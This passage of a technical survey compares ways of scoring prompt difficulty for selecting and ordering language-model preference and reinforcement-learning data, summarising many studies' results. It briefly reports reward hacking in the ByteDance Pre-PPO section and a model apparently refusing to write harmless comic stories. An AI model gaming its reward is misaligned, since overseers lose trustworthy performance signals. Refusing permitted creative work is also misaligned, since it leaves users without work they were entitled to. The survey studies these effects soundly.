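The judge here rated how useful a prompt was for training, not how hard it was. All five filters lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result and raised the WildBench result, and four raised the Arena-Hard result. A sixth filter, which used the tags to increase variety, followed the same pattern. Most of these differences are only one to three points, so they are better evidence that the filters brought no general improvement than that they did harm. The gains on Arena-Hard and WildBench may come partly from the test prompts, which are demanding requests like those that some of the filters favour.

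Smaller training sets may explain some of the losses on AlpacaEval 2. For the tag filter, Yu and colleagues also trained on 10,000 random prompts and scored the policies with ArmoRM on their validation prompts. Filtering by tag count made almost no difference when the training sets were the same size. The policy trained on the random set scored 0.1820, and those trained on 10,000 prompts with at least two, three, four or five tags per prompt scored between 0.1812 and 0.1826. Training on the full 20,000 prompts gave a score of 0.1831.

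IFD's fall on Arena-Hard is too large to dismiss as noise, since its 95% confidence interval (30.5 to 34.7) lies entirely below the interval without filtering (35.9 to 40.1). Answer length is a likely cause. The policy trained on high-IFD prompts wrote AlpacaEval answers that were 22% shorter, and its win rate fell by 8.3 points before correction for length but only 0.8 points after. The standard Arena-Hard score is not corrected for length. It is also unclear which prompts the filter kept, because Yu and colleagues write that they removed the quarter with the lowest IFD, yet the 9,902 prompts it kept are only half of the set.

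Mean reward did better than any of these scorers on the validation prompts. When Yu and colleagues kept the half of the prompts with the highest mean reward, the score rose to 0.1849, while the best results for perplexity and IFD were 0.1833 and 0.1835. This filter works in the opposite direction from the others, keeping the prompts that the policy already answers well. It also had an unfair advantage, since ArmoRM supplied both the mean rewards and the grades.

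He and colleagues' low-variance prompts beat prompts chosen by two-model quality ratings by 2.2 points. They call these ratings "InsTag", which is misleading because the ratings do not count tags. The result is evidence against choosing prompts by a judge's quality rating, but it does not show whether tag counts or another measure of difficulty would have done better.

### What do the scores mistake for difficulty?

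Long conversations can look difficult just because they are long. The Deita scorer rates each turn separately and adds the scores, so ten easy questions can outrank one hard question. Lu and colleagues also tag each turn separately and report the number of tags per conversation, which may have a similar effect.

Elaborate wording also raises scores. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the original prompt is "Rate the given restaurant based on your experience", followed by the name Pizzeria Garden. ChatGPT's side-by-side score rises from 2 to 5 as the rewrites ask for a "meticulous and multifaceted" analysis of the cooking, staff and atmosphere. Every version is impossible to answer because a language model has never eaten there and the prompt provides no facts about the restaurant, so only the wording changes the score.

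Scores based on the policy's answers aren't affected by fancy wording, but they don't distinguish a hard prompt from one that is broken or that the policy won't answer. In WildChat, Yu and colleagues found a cluster of 804 prompts that consisted of scenes from film scripts with no instructions. About 90% of the rejected responses were short and had below-median rewards. Another cluster of 466 prompts mostly asked for comic stories about fictional characters, including a crude one about Shrek. The rejected responses in this cluster were even shorter and had lower rewards, probably because Llama tended to refuse to write the stories. Both clusters would probably look difficult by mean reward, although the first needs clearer instructions and the second needs a policy that will write the stories.

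A developer could separate some of these cases by giving the same prompts to a stronger model. If the stronger model answers well and the policy doesn't, the prompt is probably hard for the policy. If both do badly, the prompt may be broken or hard for both, and a person would have to look at it.

Most human checks of these methods have not tested whether they measure difficulty. Lu and colleagues asked three people to review 40 cases, and the majority found no errors in the tags. This is evidence that the tags are accurate, but not that a prompt with more tags is harder. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had people compare the trained models' answers. In Liu and colleagues' study, a model trained with the full Deita method, which also selects for quality and variety, won 34% of comparisons against one trained on a random sample and lost 23%.

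When difficulty scores are used to choose training prompts, they should measure how hard each prompt is for the policy. Even a perfect match with human ratings would not show that they do, because different tasks are hard for people and for models. Translating a contract into five languages, for example, is beyond most people but easy for a language model.

### Why do difficulty scores go out of date?

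A difficulty score describes a prompt and a model together, so it changes when the model does. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, makes this precise. It gives the probability of a correct answer as $\sigma(a - d_x)$, where $a$ is the test-taker's ability, $d_x$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose training raises the policy's ability from 0 to 2:

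| Difficulty $d_x$ | Pass rate before training | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
| −2 | 88% | 98% |

Before training, a developer who wanted prompts that the policy solves about half the time would have picked the middle prompt. After training, the policy nearly always solves that prompt, and the one that looked too hard is now the right choice. The order of the prompts stays the same in this example, so a ranking goes out of date more slowly than a cut-off. But real policies improve unevenly, so the ranking changes too. Training on code, for example, makes programming prompts easier relative to legal ones.

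Prompt-only scores never change because they don't depend on the policy. The Deita scorer was trained using a version of ChatGPT released in June 2023, so it gives its highest score to prompts that seemed too complex for a model of that time. Such a scorer may still rank prompts usefully, but its scores don't show which prompts the current policy fails on.

Li and colleagues call IFD model-specific and compute it with the model they are about to train, but they also cite a follow-up study, *Superfiltering*, which found that weak models give IFD scores consistent with those of strong ones. A small model can therefore score a large pool with little compute. The finding also suggests that IFD depends more on the prompt and response than on what a particular model has yet to learn.

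Keeping the policy's own scores up to date takes a lot of computation. Rescoring 20,000 prompts requires 1.28 million responses at 64 per prompt, and 160,000 even at eight per prompt. A developer who runs DPO once on a fixed dataset can score the pool once and accept that the scores describe the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy already answers each training prompt several times, so fresh pass rates and mean rewards require almost no extra computation. But only the prompts still in use get fresh scores. A developer who removes a prompt early on because the policy always fails it would have to retest it to find out whether it has become solvable.

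## Should the hardest prompts be kept or left out?

Researchers who tested this reached opposite answers. ByteDance improved its models by adding only the new prompts that scored worst. Others got better results by removing the hardest quarter or half of their data, or by choosing prompts of medium difficulty. The definition of "hard" differs in nearly every study, which explains part of the disagreement.

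### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with one million prompts for reinforcement learning at ByteDance and collected five million more. Training on all six million gave an overall score of 37.7 on ByteDance's own tests, the same as training on the original million, and the score began to fall after about 3,500 steps.

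For most tasks, the reward came from a model that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. The reference was a known correct solution for reasoning tasks, and for other tasks it was the response a reward model chose as the best of several from the supervised fine-tuned model. A reward of 0.5 meant the policy's answer was as good as the reference, and the answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above that. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found many were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns that raised the score without improving the answer, which is known as reward hacking. The hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

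Their selection rule, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps the new prompts with the lowest scores. Shen and colleagues normalised the scores within each domain, so that poems were compared only with poems, and added the lowest-scoring 10% to the original million prompts. They selected the prompts with a model of about 25 billion parameters and reused the selection for one of about 150 billion. The table gives overall scores on two test sets, the second of which is harder.

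| Model and test set | Original prompts | Pre-PPO and new task order |
|---|---|---|
| 25B, first set | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| 25B, second set | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| 150B, first set | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| 150B, second set | 34.0 | 35.4 |

Human evaluators also preferred the new version of the larger model, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4 (p = 0.01). Of the five skills, only science and mathematics showed a significant gain.

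These results combine Pre-PPO with a second change, training on coding and mathematics first. For the larger model on the second test set, Pre-PPO alone raised the score from 34.0 to 35.1, and the new task order added 0.3. Most of that gain therefore came from prompt selection. The human evaluation covered only the combined method, so its results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

When Shen and colleagues kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, performance fell noticeably. They conclude that good prompts are scarce. Their main experiments do not include a run with a random 10% of the new prompts, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on choosing prompts with low scores.

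The gain may also have little to do with difficulty. Pre-PPO removed high-scoring prompts for creative writing and role-play, where the responses differed greatly in wording, and high-scoring mathematics and logic problems, where they differed only slightly. Putting the mathematics and logic problems back improved the results a little more. High-scoring prompts apparently did no harm where the reference was a correct solution, so Pre-PPO may work mainly by removing prompts on which the policy can earn high rewards for poor responses.

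Test scores during training fit this explanation. They rose throughout on tasks that a program checked, but peaked at about 2,100 steps and then declined on tasks where the reference was only the best of several sampled responses.

### Leaving out the pairs with the highest loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for the opposite policy. They measure difficulty by validation loss, the DPO loss on pairs that a model has not trained on:

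1. They split the labelled pairs into two random halves and train a model with DPO on each half.
2. Each model computes its loss on the half it has not seen.
3. They repeat this with three different splits, which gives six models and three losses for every pair.
4. They average the three losses and rank the pairs.

A high loss means that models trained on similar data fail to predict the label. The score is computed for a pair of responses and requires the label, so filtering by it doesn't reduce the cost of annotation.

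Gao and colleagues trained four models ten times each on different subsets and recorded when each model learned to separate the responses in each of 300 test pairs. The ranking of the pairs was much the same across runs and models. For each model, the average step at which it learned a pair correlated at 0.92 or higher with the pair's average validation loss.

Their main experiment used four supervised fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2) and two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller set of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. They trained each model in three ways:

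- on all the pairs in random order
- on all the pairs, from lowest to highest loss
- on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of the Argilla set, in random order

ArmoRM then compared the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval prompts. With both datasets, all four models did better when trained on the easier pairs, and in the sorted runs their performance dropped once training reached the difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Most of the benefit came from leaving them out rather than from the order of the rest.

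The gains were also large with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback gave Mistral a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO. Llama's win rates were 24.9% and 18.2%, respectively. But Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO scores from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gains.

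### Are these pairs too difficult or badly labelled?

Gao and colleagues believe that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity, so it can't yet learn why one response is better. They also tested a simpler explanation, that the labels are wrong. When they reversed the labels on the 40% of Argilla pairs with the highest loss, performance still dropped. Reversing only the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM identified as errors raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than leaving out the difficult half did.

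The first test can detect labels that are mostly reversed, but not labels that are close to random:

| Wrong labels before reversal | Wrong labels after reversal |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% |

If the two responses in a pair are about equally good, the label is nearly random, and reversing many such labels changes nothing on average. Even when 30% of the labels are wrong, which is a lot of noise, reversing labels makes things worse. Gao and colleagues ran this test on the cleaner of their two datasets. The difficult pairs did more damage on the other, UltraFeedback, which they acknowledge contains mislabelled examples.

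Better evidence for their explanation comes from models of different sizes. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on growing shares of the Argilla set, starting with the easiest pairs. The share that worked best rose from 64% for the smallest model to 81% for the largest, as expected if larger models can learn from harder pairs. But larger models may also be better at predicting correct labels. Correctly labelled pairs would then move towards the easy end of the ranking, leaving unreliable ones at the hard end, which would also raise the best share.

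Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, found the opposite with nearly the same measure. They kept the tenth of the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, and so the highest DPO loss. On UltraFeedback, the trained policy had a length-controlled win rate of 18.4%, against 17.5% for a random tenth and 18.4% for the full set. This advantage over a random tenth is much smaller than the effect Gao and colleagues report. Neither study explains the contradiction, but one difference is that Qi, Xu and Jin computed the gap with a separate model that had already gone through preference training.

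### Prompts with a low average reward

Pre-PPO ranks prompts by reward, while the validation-loss method ranks labelled pairs. *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison with Pre-PPO because it also ranks prompts by reward. They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and called the quarter of prompts with the lowest mean reward hard. They then sampled five responses per prompt for DPO and paired the best with the worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The figures for easier prompts are averages over three random sets of the same size from the other three-quarters.

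| Policy | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Training on hard prompts improved every policy, but Tulu and Mistral improved less than they did with easier prompts. Adding the hard quarter to the rest of the data also slightly lowered their results. The difference between hard and easier prompts almost disappeared for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the strongest of the three at the start. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a capable enough policy can learn from prompts that would hold back a weaker one.

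One possible problem with hard prompts is that even the best of five responses is poor. Xiao and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing the best of 20 responses for the hardest prompts, or by taking the chosen response from Llama 3 70B Instruct. Neither change improved the final policy, so a better example to imitate was not enough, at least in this set-up.

Xiao and colleagues also rank prompts by raw rewards, which may not be comparable between prompts. Pre-PPO partly avoids this problem because it scores each answer against a reference for the same prompt.

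### Why medium difficulty should teach the most

The argument for the middle is clearest when a program marks each response as right or wrong. Let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the policy's pass rate. The average reward is $p$. Squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing, so the average squared reward is also $p$, and the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

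This is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the policy always passes or always fails.

| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that eight responses include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 34% |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 34% |

The last column matters for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for such tasks. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group of responses, so a group of eight responses that are all right or all wrong provides no learning signal.

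If one of eight answers is right, standardising gives it a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. If four are right, the weights are +1 and −1. The squared weights add up to eight in both cases, so difficulty affects how often a group is mixed (has both right and wrong answers) much more than it affects the total weight of a mixed group. A prompt doesn't need a pass rate near one half to be useful, since 83% of groups are still mixed at a pass rate of 0.2.

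Pass rates of 0.05 and 0.95 give the same variance, but only the harder prompt becomes more useful as the policy improves.

This helps to explain why training on hard problems worked best in an experiment that Pikus, Tiwari and Ye report in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025). They estimated pass rates on GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, from five attempts at each problem. They then trained each model with GRPO on a tenth of the problems. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

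| Policy | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The hardest tenth came first every time, though its lead over a random tenth was only 0.9 to 4.7 points. The middle tenth did no better than a random one. This need not contradict the theory, because the middle of this pool is not the same as a pass rate of one half. With Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest problems produced mixed groups, compared with 25% on the middle problems and 4% on the easiest. The hardest school exercises were the ones this policy sometimes solved. The hardest tenth of a pool of research mathematics might have produced no right answers.

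Pikus and colleagues also report that only the policy trained on hard problems improved on AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition. That policy solved six of the 15 problems (40.0%) within eight attempts, up from five (33.3%) before training.

Medium difficulty also worked best in a study of preference data. For *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) generated 48,000 prompts, each with four to six constraints that code can check. One prompt asks for a study guide on the American Revolution with exactly seven parentheses, the eighth sentence in capitals, a specified opening sentence and a one-line summary at the end. They scored each response by the share of constraints it met, then paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones.

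Kim and colleagues found that moderately difficult prompts led to the best results across their tests, including the more complex ones. Part of the reason is that very hard prompts yield few pairs. If a policy meets each constraint independently 80% of the time, it meets all of them in 41% of responses to prompts with four constraints, but only 26% with six. Even when the datasets were the same size, the policy learned less from the hardest prompts. In this study, a developer can set the difficulty when writing a prompt, before sampling any responses.

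### Following the middle as the policy improves

A filter applied once, before training, goes out of date as the policy improves. In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each prompt changed the policy during reinforcement learning with checkable answers, using the size of the prompt's gradient adjusted for response length. Prompts of intermediate difficulty had the largest effect, and at any given difficulty, the effect was larger when the policy was less certain of each next token. But many prompts moved between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000.

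Their method, HIVE, selects prompts in two stages before the policy generates any new responses:

1. It looks at past results. Each time in a row that a prompt's responses are all right or all wrong, its chance of selection falls, but not to zero, so the policy may meet it again later.
2. It checks the remaining candidates against the current policy. The policy reads each prompt, and HIVE measures how uncertain it is about the prompt's own next tokens. The half with the higher uncertainty go on to training.

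The second stage took 0.82 seconds per step, compared with 147 seconds for generating responses, because the policy only has to process the prompts.

Wu and colleagues compared HIVE with dynamic sampling, which generates responses first and then discards groups that are all correct or all incorrect. Across five models, HIVE's average on six mathematics benchmarks ranged from 0.8 points lower to 1.9 points higher than dynamic sampling's. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, HIVE needed 3.9 million responses instead of 13.1 million, and training took 86 hours instead of 198. That model had the largest gain in accuracy, but nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark.

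A filter applied once before training did worse than dynamic sampling on all five models, by 1.5 to 10.5 points. This supports updating the selection as the policy improves. Since programs supplied all the rewards, HIVE saves computation rather than preference labels. Nobody has shown that uncertainty about a prompt's text would identify the prompts most worth labelling.

### How much of the conflict is about the word "hard"?

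A prompt can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another. If a policy writes two excellent poems about autumn, the average reward is high, but the margin between the poems is small, and a labeller may choose almost at random. If the policy solves a competition problem once in 20 attempts, the pass rate is low, but a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one with certainty.

High loss is also different from a small margin. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) ranks UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the two responses' scores and calls those with the smallest differences difficult, many of which are subtle or ambiguous comparisons. Validation loss also depends on the label. The loss is 0.13 if the model's implicit reward is 2 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response's reward is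 2 lower. Ranking pairs from lowest to highest loss therefore puts those with a higher implicit reward for the rejected response at the hard end, after the near-ties.

| Meaning of "hard" | What it describes | Best result in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Low score against a reference (Shen and colleagues) | Prompt | Adding the lowest tenth |
| Low mean reward (Xiao and colleagues) | Prompt | Dropping hard prompts, for weaker policies |
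| High validation loss (Gao and colleagues) | Labelled pair | Dropping the hardest pairs |
| Low pass rate (Pikus and colleagues) | Prompt with a checkable answer | Keeping the hardest tenth |
| Number of constraints (Kim and colleagues) | Prompt | Medium difficulty |

When these meanings are kept separate, the results for prompts with checkable answers largely agree. Pikus and colleagues favour the hardest problems in an easy pool and Wu and colleagues favour intermediate ones, but both want prompts that the current policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

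Pre-PPO and the validation-loss filter also conflict less than they first appear to, since both may work by removing the data with the least trustworthy rewards or labels. Pre-PPO drops prompts whose high rewards often turned out to be false, and Gao and colleagues drop pairs whose labels other models can't predict. For the validation-loss filter this explanation is only a possibility, because Gao and colleagues' tests suggest that the dropped pairs exceed the model's capacity, though they don't rule out near-random labels.

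The disagreement between Shen and colleagues at ByteDance and Xiao and colleagues is harder to explain, because both rank prompts by low reward. Shen and colleagues used PPO, which samples new responses throughout training, so the policy can build on an occasional success. Xiao and colleagues used DPO with one fixed set of pairs. ByteDance's models were also much larger, and Xiao and colleagues found that hard prompts did less harm to a stronger policy. But even with their strongest policy, hard prompts only did as well as easier ones. Greater capability could explain why hard prompts were not a disadvantage at ByteDance, but not why adding them was better than adding the other prompts.

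## Does it help to go from easy prompts to hard ones?

A developer who doubts the value of hard prompts can train on them last instead of dropping them. Curriculum learning means training on examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2009 and found that models learned faster this way than from randomly ordered examples. The evidence is weaker for preference training. Several methods that use an easy-to-hard order have beaten ordinary DPO, but they usually changed something else too, and a controlled study on reasoning problems found no consistent benefit from the order alone.

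A developer can put any of these in order:

- the prompts sent for labelling, so that annotators see easy prompts in early rounds and hard ones in later rounds
- the prompts used in training
- the pairs of responses used in training

Researchers have mostly tested the order in which a model trains on pairs that already have labels. But only the order of labelling affects which labels a developer buys, since the money may run out before labellers reach the hard prompts.

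### Hard prompts can have easy pairs

A hard prompt can have a pair that is easy to judge, for example if one response is a sensible legal clause and the other is an apology for not understanding the request. Sorting by prompt difficulty can therefore leave pair difficulty almost random, and the reverse is also true. Crossing the two gives nine groups:

| | Clear difference between responses | Moderate difference | Small difference |
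|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | A | B | C |
| Medium prompt | D | E | F |
| Hard prompt | G | H | I |

Most curricula for preference data go through this grid column by column and don't account for prompt difficulty. Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) introduced one for DPO, called Curri-DPO or Curry-DPO, in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, use the same order but switch to supervised fine-tuning for the closest pairs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, train reward models in a similar order. A developer could also score both kinds of difficulty and go through the grid diagonally.

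| Curriculum | Order of the groups |
|---|---|
| Prompt difficulty only | A, B, C → D, E, F → G, H, I |
| Pattnaik and colleagues | A, D, G → B, E, H → C, F, I |
| Pang and colleagues | A, D, G → B, E, H → C, F, I, with fine-tuning on the closest pairs |
| Lin and colleagues | A, D, G → B, E, H → C, F, I, with different prompts in each stage |
| Both kinds of difficulty | A → B, D → C, E, G → F, H → I |

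The diagonal order puts groups C and G in the same stage, although they pose different problems. Labels in group C may be little better than random. Labels in group G are reliable, but the policy may not be able to produce the better response. A developer who worries about noisy labels would go column by column, and one who worries that the prompts are too hard for the policy would go row by row.

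### Starting with the clearest pairs

Curri-DPO starts with four responses to each prompt, which GPT-4 or people rank from best to worst:

1. The best response forms an easy pair with the worst, a medium pair with the third and a hard pair with the second.
2. The policy trains on all the easy pairs, then the medium ones, then the hard ones, in random order within each stage.
3. After each stage, the current policy becomes the new reference model.

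With Zephyr-7B, Pattnaik and colleagues report an MT-Bench score of 7.43, and win rates on three other test sets up to 7.5% higher than with standard DPO. The order may not explain all of the improvement, because Curri-DPO also trains on three pairs per prompt, where standard DPO usually has one. It also replaces the reference model during training, which resets every pair to its full starting weight and lets the policy move further from the original model than a fixed reference would.

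"Easy" is also relative to each prompt, so one prompt's easy pair can have a smaller score gap than another's hard pair. For example, if the four responses to one prompt score 9, 9, 8 and 8, its easy pair has a gap of 1, while the hard pair for a prompt with scores of 9, 5, 2 and 1 has a gap of 4. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), which applies a similar idea to image generators, also measures difficulty by how far apart two samples are in a ranking.

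Pang and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting all of UltraFeedback by the difference between the two responses' ratings. They run DPO on most of the pairs, starting with the largest differences. For the 7,387 pairs with a difference below 0.5, they fine-tune the policy to imitate only the chosen response.

They do this because the DPO loss can fall while the policy becomes less likely to give the chosen response. For example, the loss falls if training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3. Pang and colleagues argue that this happens most often when the two responses are very similar. Fine-tuning on the chosen response prevents its probability from falling.

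| Policy and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, plain (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, new method | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, new method | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are large, but Llama's Arena-Hard score fell by almost four points. The DPO models were public releases trained by another team, so differences in settings may explain part of the results.

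The method is also sensitive to small changes. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, which changed the number of fine-tuning pairs to 18,653, Llama's length-controlled win rate dropped to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO. It was 8.7% when they swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, and 7.1% when they sorted by a reward model's scores instead of the original ratings. These changes should have mattered less if the benefit came from a general easy-to-hard order.

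### Curricula for reward models

Lin and colleagues build pairs of known difficulty instead of sorting existing ones. They ask a model for some responses with instructions to answer well, some with instructions to answer badly, and some with no extra instructions. The reward model then trains in four stages, each with a quarter of the prompts:

1. A deliberately good response against a deliberately bad one.
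2. An ordinary response against a deliberately bad one.
3. A deliberately good response against an ordinary one.
4. Two ordinary responses, with Llama 3.3 70B judging which is better.

Only the last stage needs a judge, because the instructions determine the winner in the earlier stages. This saves labels but introduces some errors. When GPT-4o checked the assumed winners in the second and third stages, it preferred the other response in 11% to 15% of the pairs written by Gemma 2B and 1% to 3% of those written by Qwen 2.5 32B.

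Lin and colleagues trained policies with the resulting reward models and had GPT-4o compare these policies' answers with those of the untrained policy. They also tried the same four stages in other orders. Each cell gives the win rates for harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation.

| Training of the reward model | Gemma 2B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, easy to hard | 92 / 93 / 88 | 93 / 95 / 92 |
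| Four stages, shuffled | 85 / 85 / 82 | 86 / 87 / 85 |
| Four stages, hard to easy | 82 / 81 / 75 | 80 / 82 / 81 |
| Ordinary pairs only, no stages | 83 / 86 / 80 | 88 / 90 / 85 |

The order of the stages clearly mattered, but this doesn't show that going from easy to hard beats a random order. Shuffling changed only the order of whole stages, so the reward model still trained on one kind of pair at a time. With Llama, the shuffled version did no better than training on ordinary pairs alone. A fairer comparison would mix all four kinds of pair in every batch.

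The last stage may also matter more than the gradual rise in difficulty. Easy-to-hard training ends with pairs of ordinary responses, which most resemble what the reward model will score during reinforcement learning, while the reversed order ends with pairs that the model can separate by spotting deliberately bad answers.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of order. It used only pairs of ordinary responses, as many as in the unstaged run, and divided them into four stages by the size of the reward gap. When the reward model in training measured the gaps, the final policies did better than the unstaged ones in all nine combinations of policy and task, by 1 to 7 points. When a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model measured them, the staged policies did better in five combinations and worse in four. Most of these differences are the same size as the variation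 between repeated runs. This is some evidence that order helps, but by much less than the comparison of stages suggests.

### Is coding first because it is easy?

Shen and colleagues at ByteDance ordered prompts by task rather than by either kind of difficulty. They started training with coding prompts alone, gradually added mathematics, and ended with the full mixture. With the smaller model, coding performance passed the baseline's plateau within 1,000 steps. With the larger model, adding this order to Pre-PPO raised the coding score by 1.2 points and the science and mathematics score by 1.1, but the overall score by only 0.3. Performance on unfamiliar kinds of task fell by 0.8 points.

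The early steps were almost all coding, which makes the rapid progress in coding less surprising. If coding made up a fifth of the full mixture, 1,000 steps of coding alone would provide as much coding practice as 5,000 mixed steps.

Shen and colleagues ordered tasks by how trustworthy their rewards were rather than by difficulty. They put coding first because unit tests are hard to fool, and mathematics next because its rewards come from comparison with known solutions. Scores on tasks with known solutions rose until about step 2,800, well after scores on the other tasks had begun to fall. Because the policy learned the tasks with reliable rewards first, it could make progress on them before reward hacking began on the others.

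They also suggest that coding and mathematics train the policy to pick up small differences, since changing one character can make a program fail. Training first on creative responses, which have large differences between them, might make small differences harder to learn. They say they haven't tested this idea in detail.

To separate the effect of difficulty from that of reward reliability, a researcher could start one run with easy coding problems, another with hard coding problems, and a third with easy writing prompts whose rewards come from a reward model. Both coding runs should beat the writing run if reliable rewards matter, while both runs that start with easy prompts should beat the hard coding run if difficulty matters.

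Curricula that begin with the clearest pairs have the same ambiguity. Lin and colleagues compared labels from Llama 3.3 70B with human preferences on a summarisation dataset and found that the labels were less accurate on pairs where the human annotators were less confident. Labels therefore also become less reliable as a curriculum moves from easy pairs to hard ones.

### What happens when only the order changes?

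A proper test needs to compare training from easy to hard with training on the same examples in shuffled order, for the same number of updates. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, using arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. Difficulty is the number of reasoning steps in one task and, in another, the number of characters in a puzzle where each character either always lies or always tells the truth.

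Researchers trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then tested them on harder problems than any in training. They compared random sampling with several schedules, including easy to hard, hard to easy and mixtures of difficulty levels. No schedule was consistently better than random sampling.

For example, the order of problems made almost no difference when Llama 3.2 1B was trained with GRPO on problems of one to five steps. Its accuracy on six-step problems rose from 16% to 87% with random sampling and to 86% with the curriculum. On problems of 11 steps or more, it rose from 3% to 27% with random sampling and to 28% with the curriculum.

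Shuffled training may already contain a curriculum, which would partly explain the GRPO result. Problems that the policy almost never solves contribute little until the policy improves, so easier problems have their effect first, whatever the order. This can't explain why fine-tuning on worked solutions gave the same result.

These problems had exact answers and no preference labels. Mordig and colleagues also note that a curriculum might speed up learning without changing the final accuracy. According to Gao and colleagues, Kim and Lee (2024) found no clear benefit from sorting preference data by prompt length or by a model's attention scores. Either measure might be a poor guide to difficulty.

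The evidence from pretraining is more favourable. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took three curricula that had peaked early, kept only the data up to the peak, and retrained on it in random order. The shuffled runs beat training on a random draw from the full dataset, which suggests that leaving out the most difficult data helped. The ordered runs did better than the shuffled ones, but choosing curricula for their early peaks may have favoured them. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that random order makes gradients noisier late in training, mainly in models with 14 to 70 million parameters. Policies in preference training are usually about a hundred times larger or more, so this advantage of ordered data may not carry over.

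### When an order works as a filter

Even with the same examples in both runs, sorting can change how much each one counts. Many training runs lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, along a cosine curve that ends near zero. Pang and colleagues use this schedule, and they report that DPO on sorted pairs beat DPO on shuffled pairs on AlpacaEval 2. If the rate falls all the way to zero, the shares of the total learning rate are:

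| Pairs | Share in a shuffled run | Share in a run sorted from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest half | 50% | 18% |
| Hardest tenth | 10% | 0.16% |

The sorted run barely trains on the hardest tenth of pairs, which might explain its advantage. That would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that excluding difficult pairs mattered more than the order of the rest. A constant learning rate would make the comparison fairer.

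A growing pool has a similar side effect. In this method, which comes from machine translation, training starts with the easiest examples and gradually admits harder ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, apply it to DPO. They rank the pairs from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), and at step $t$ of $T$ they draw only from pairs with a rank of at most

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,t/T + c_0^2}$$

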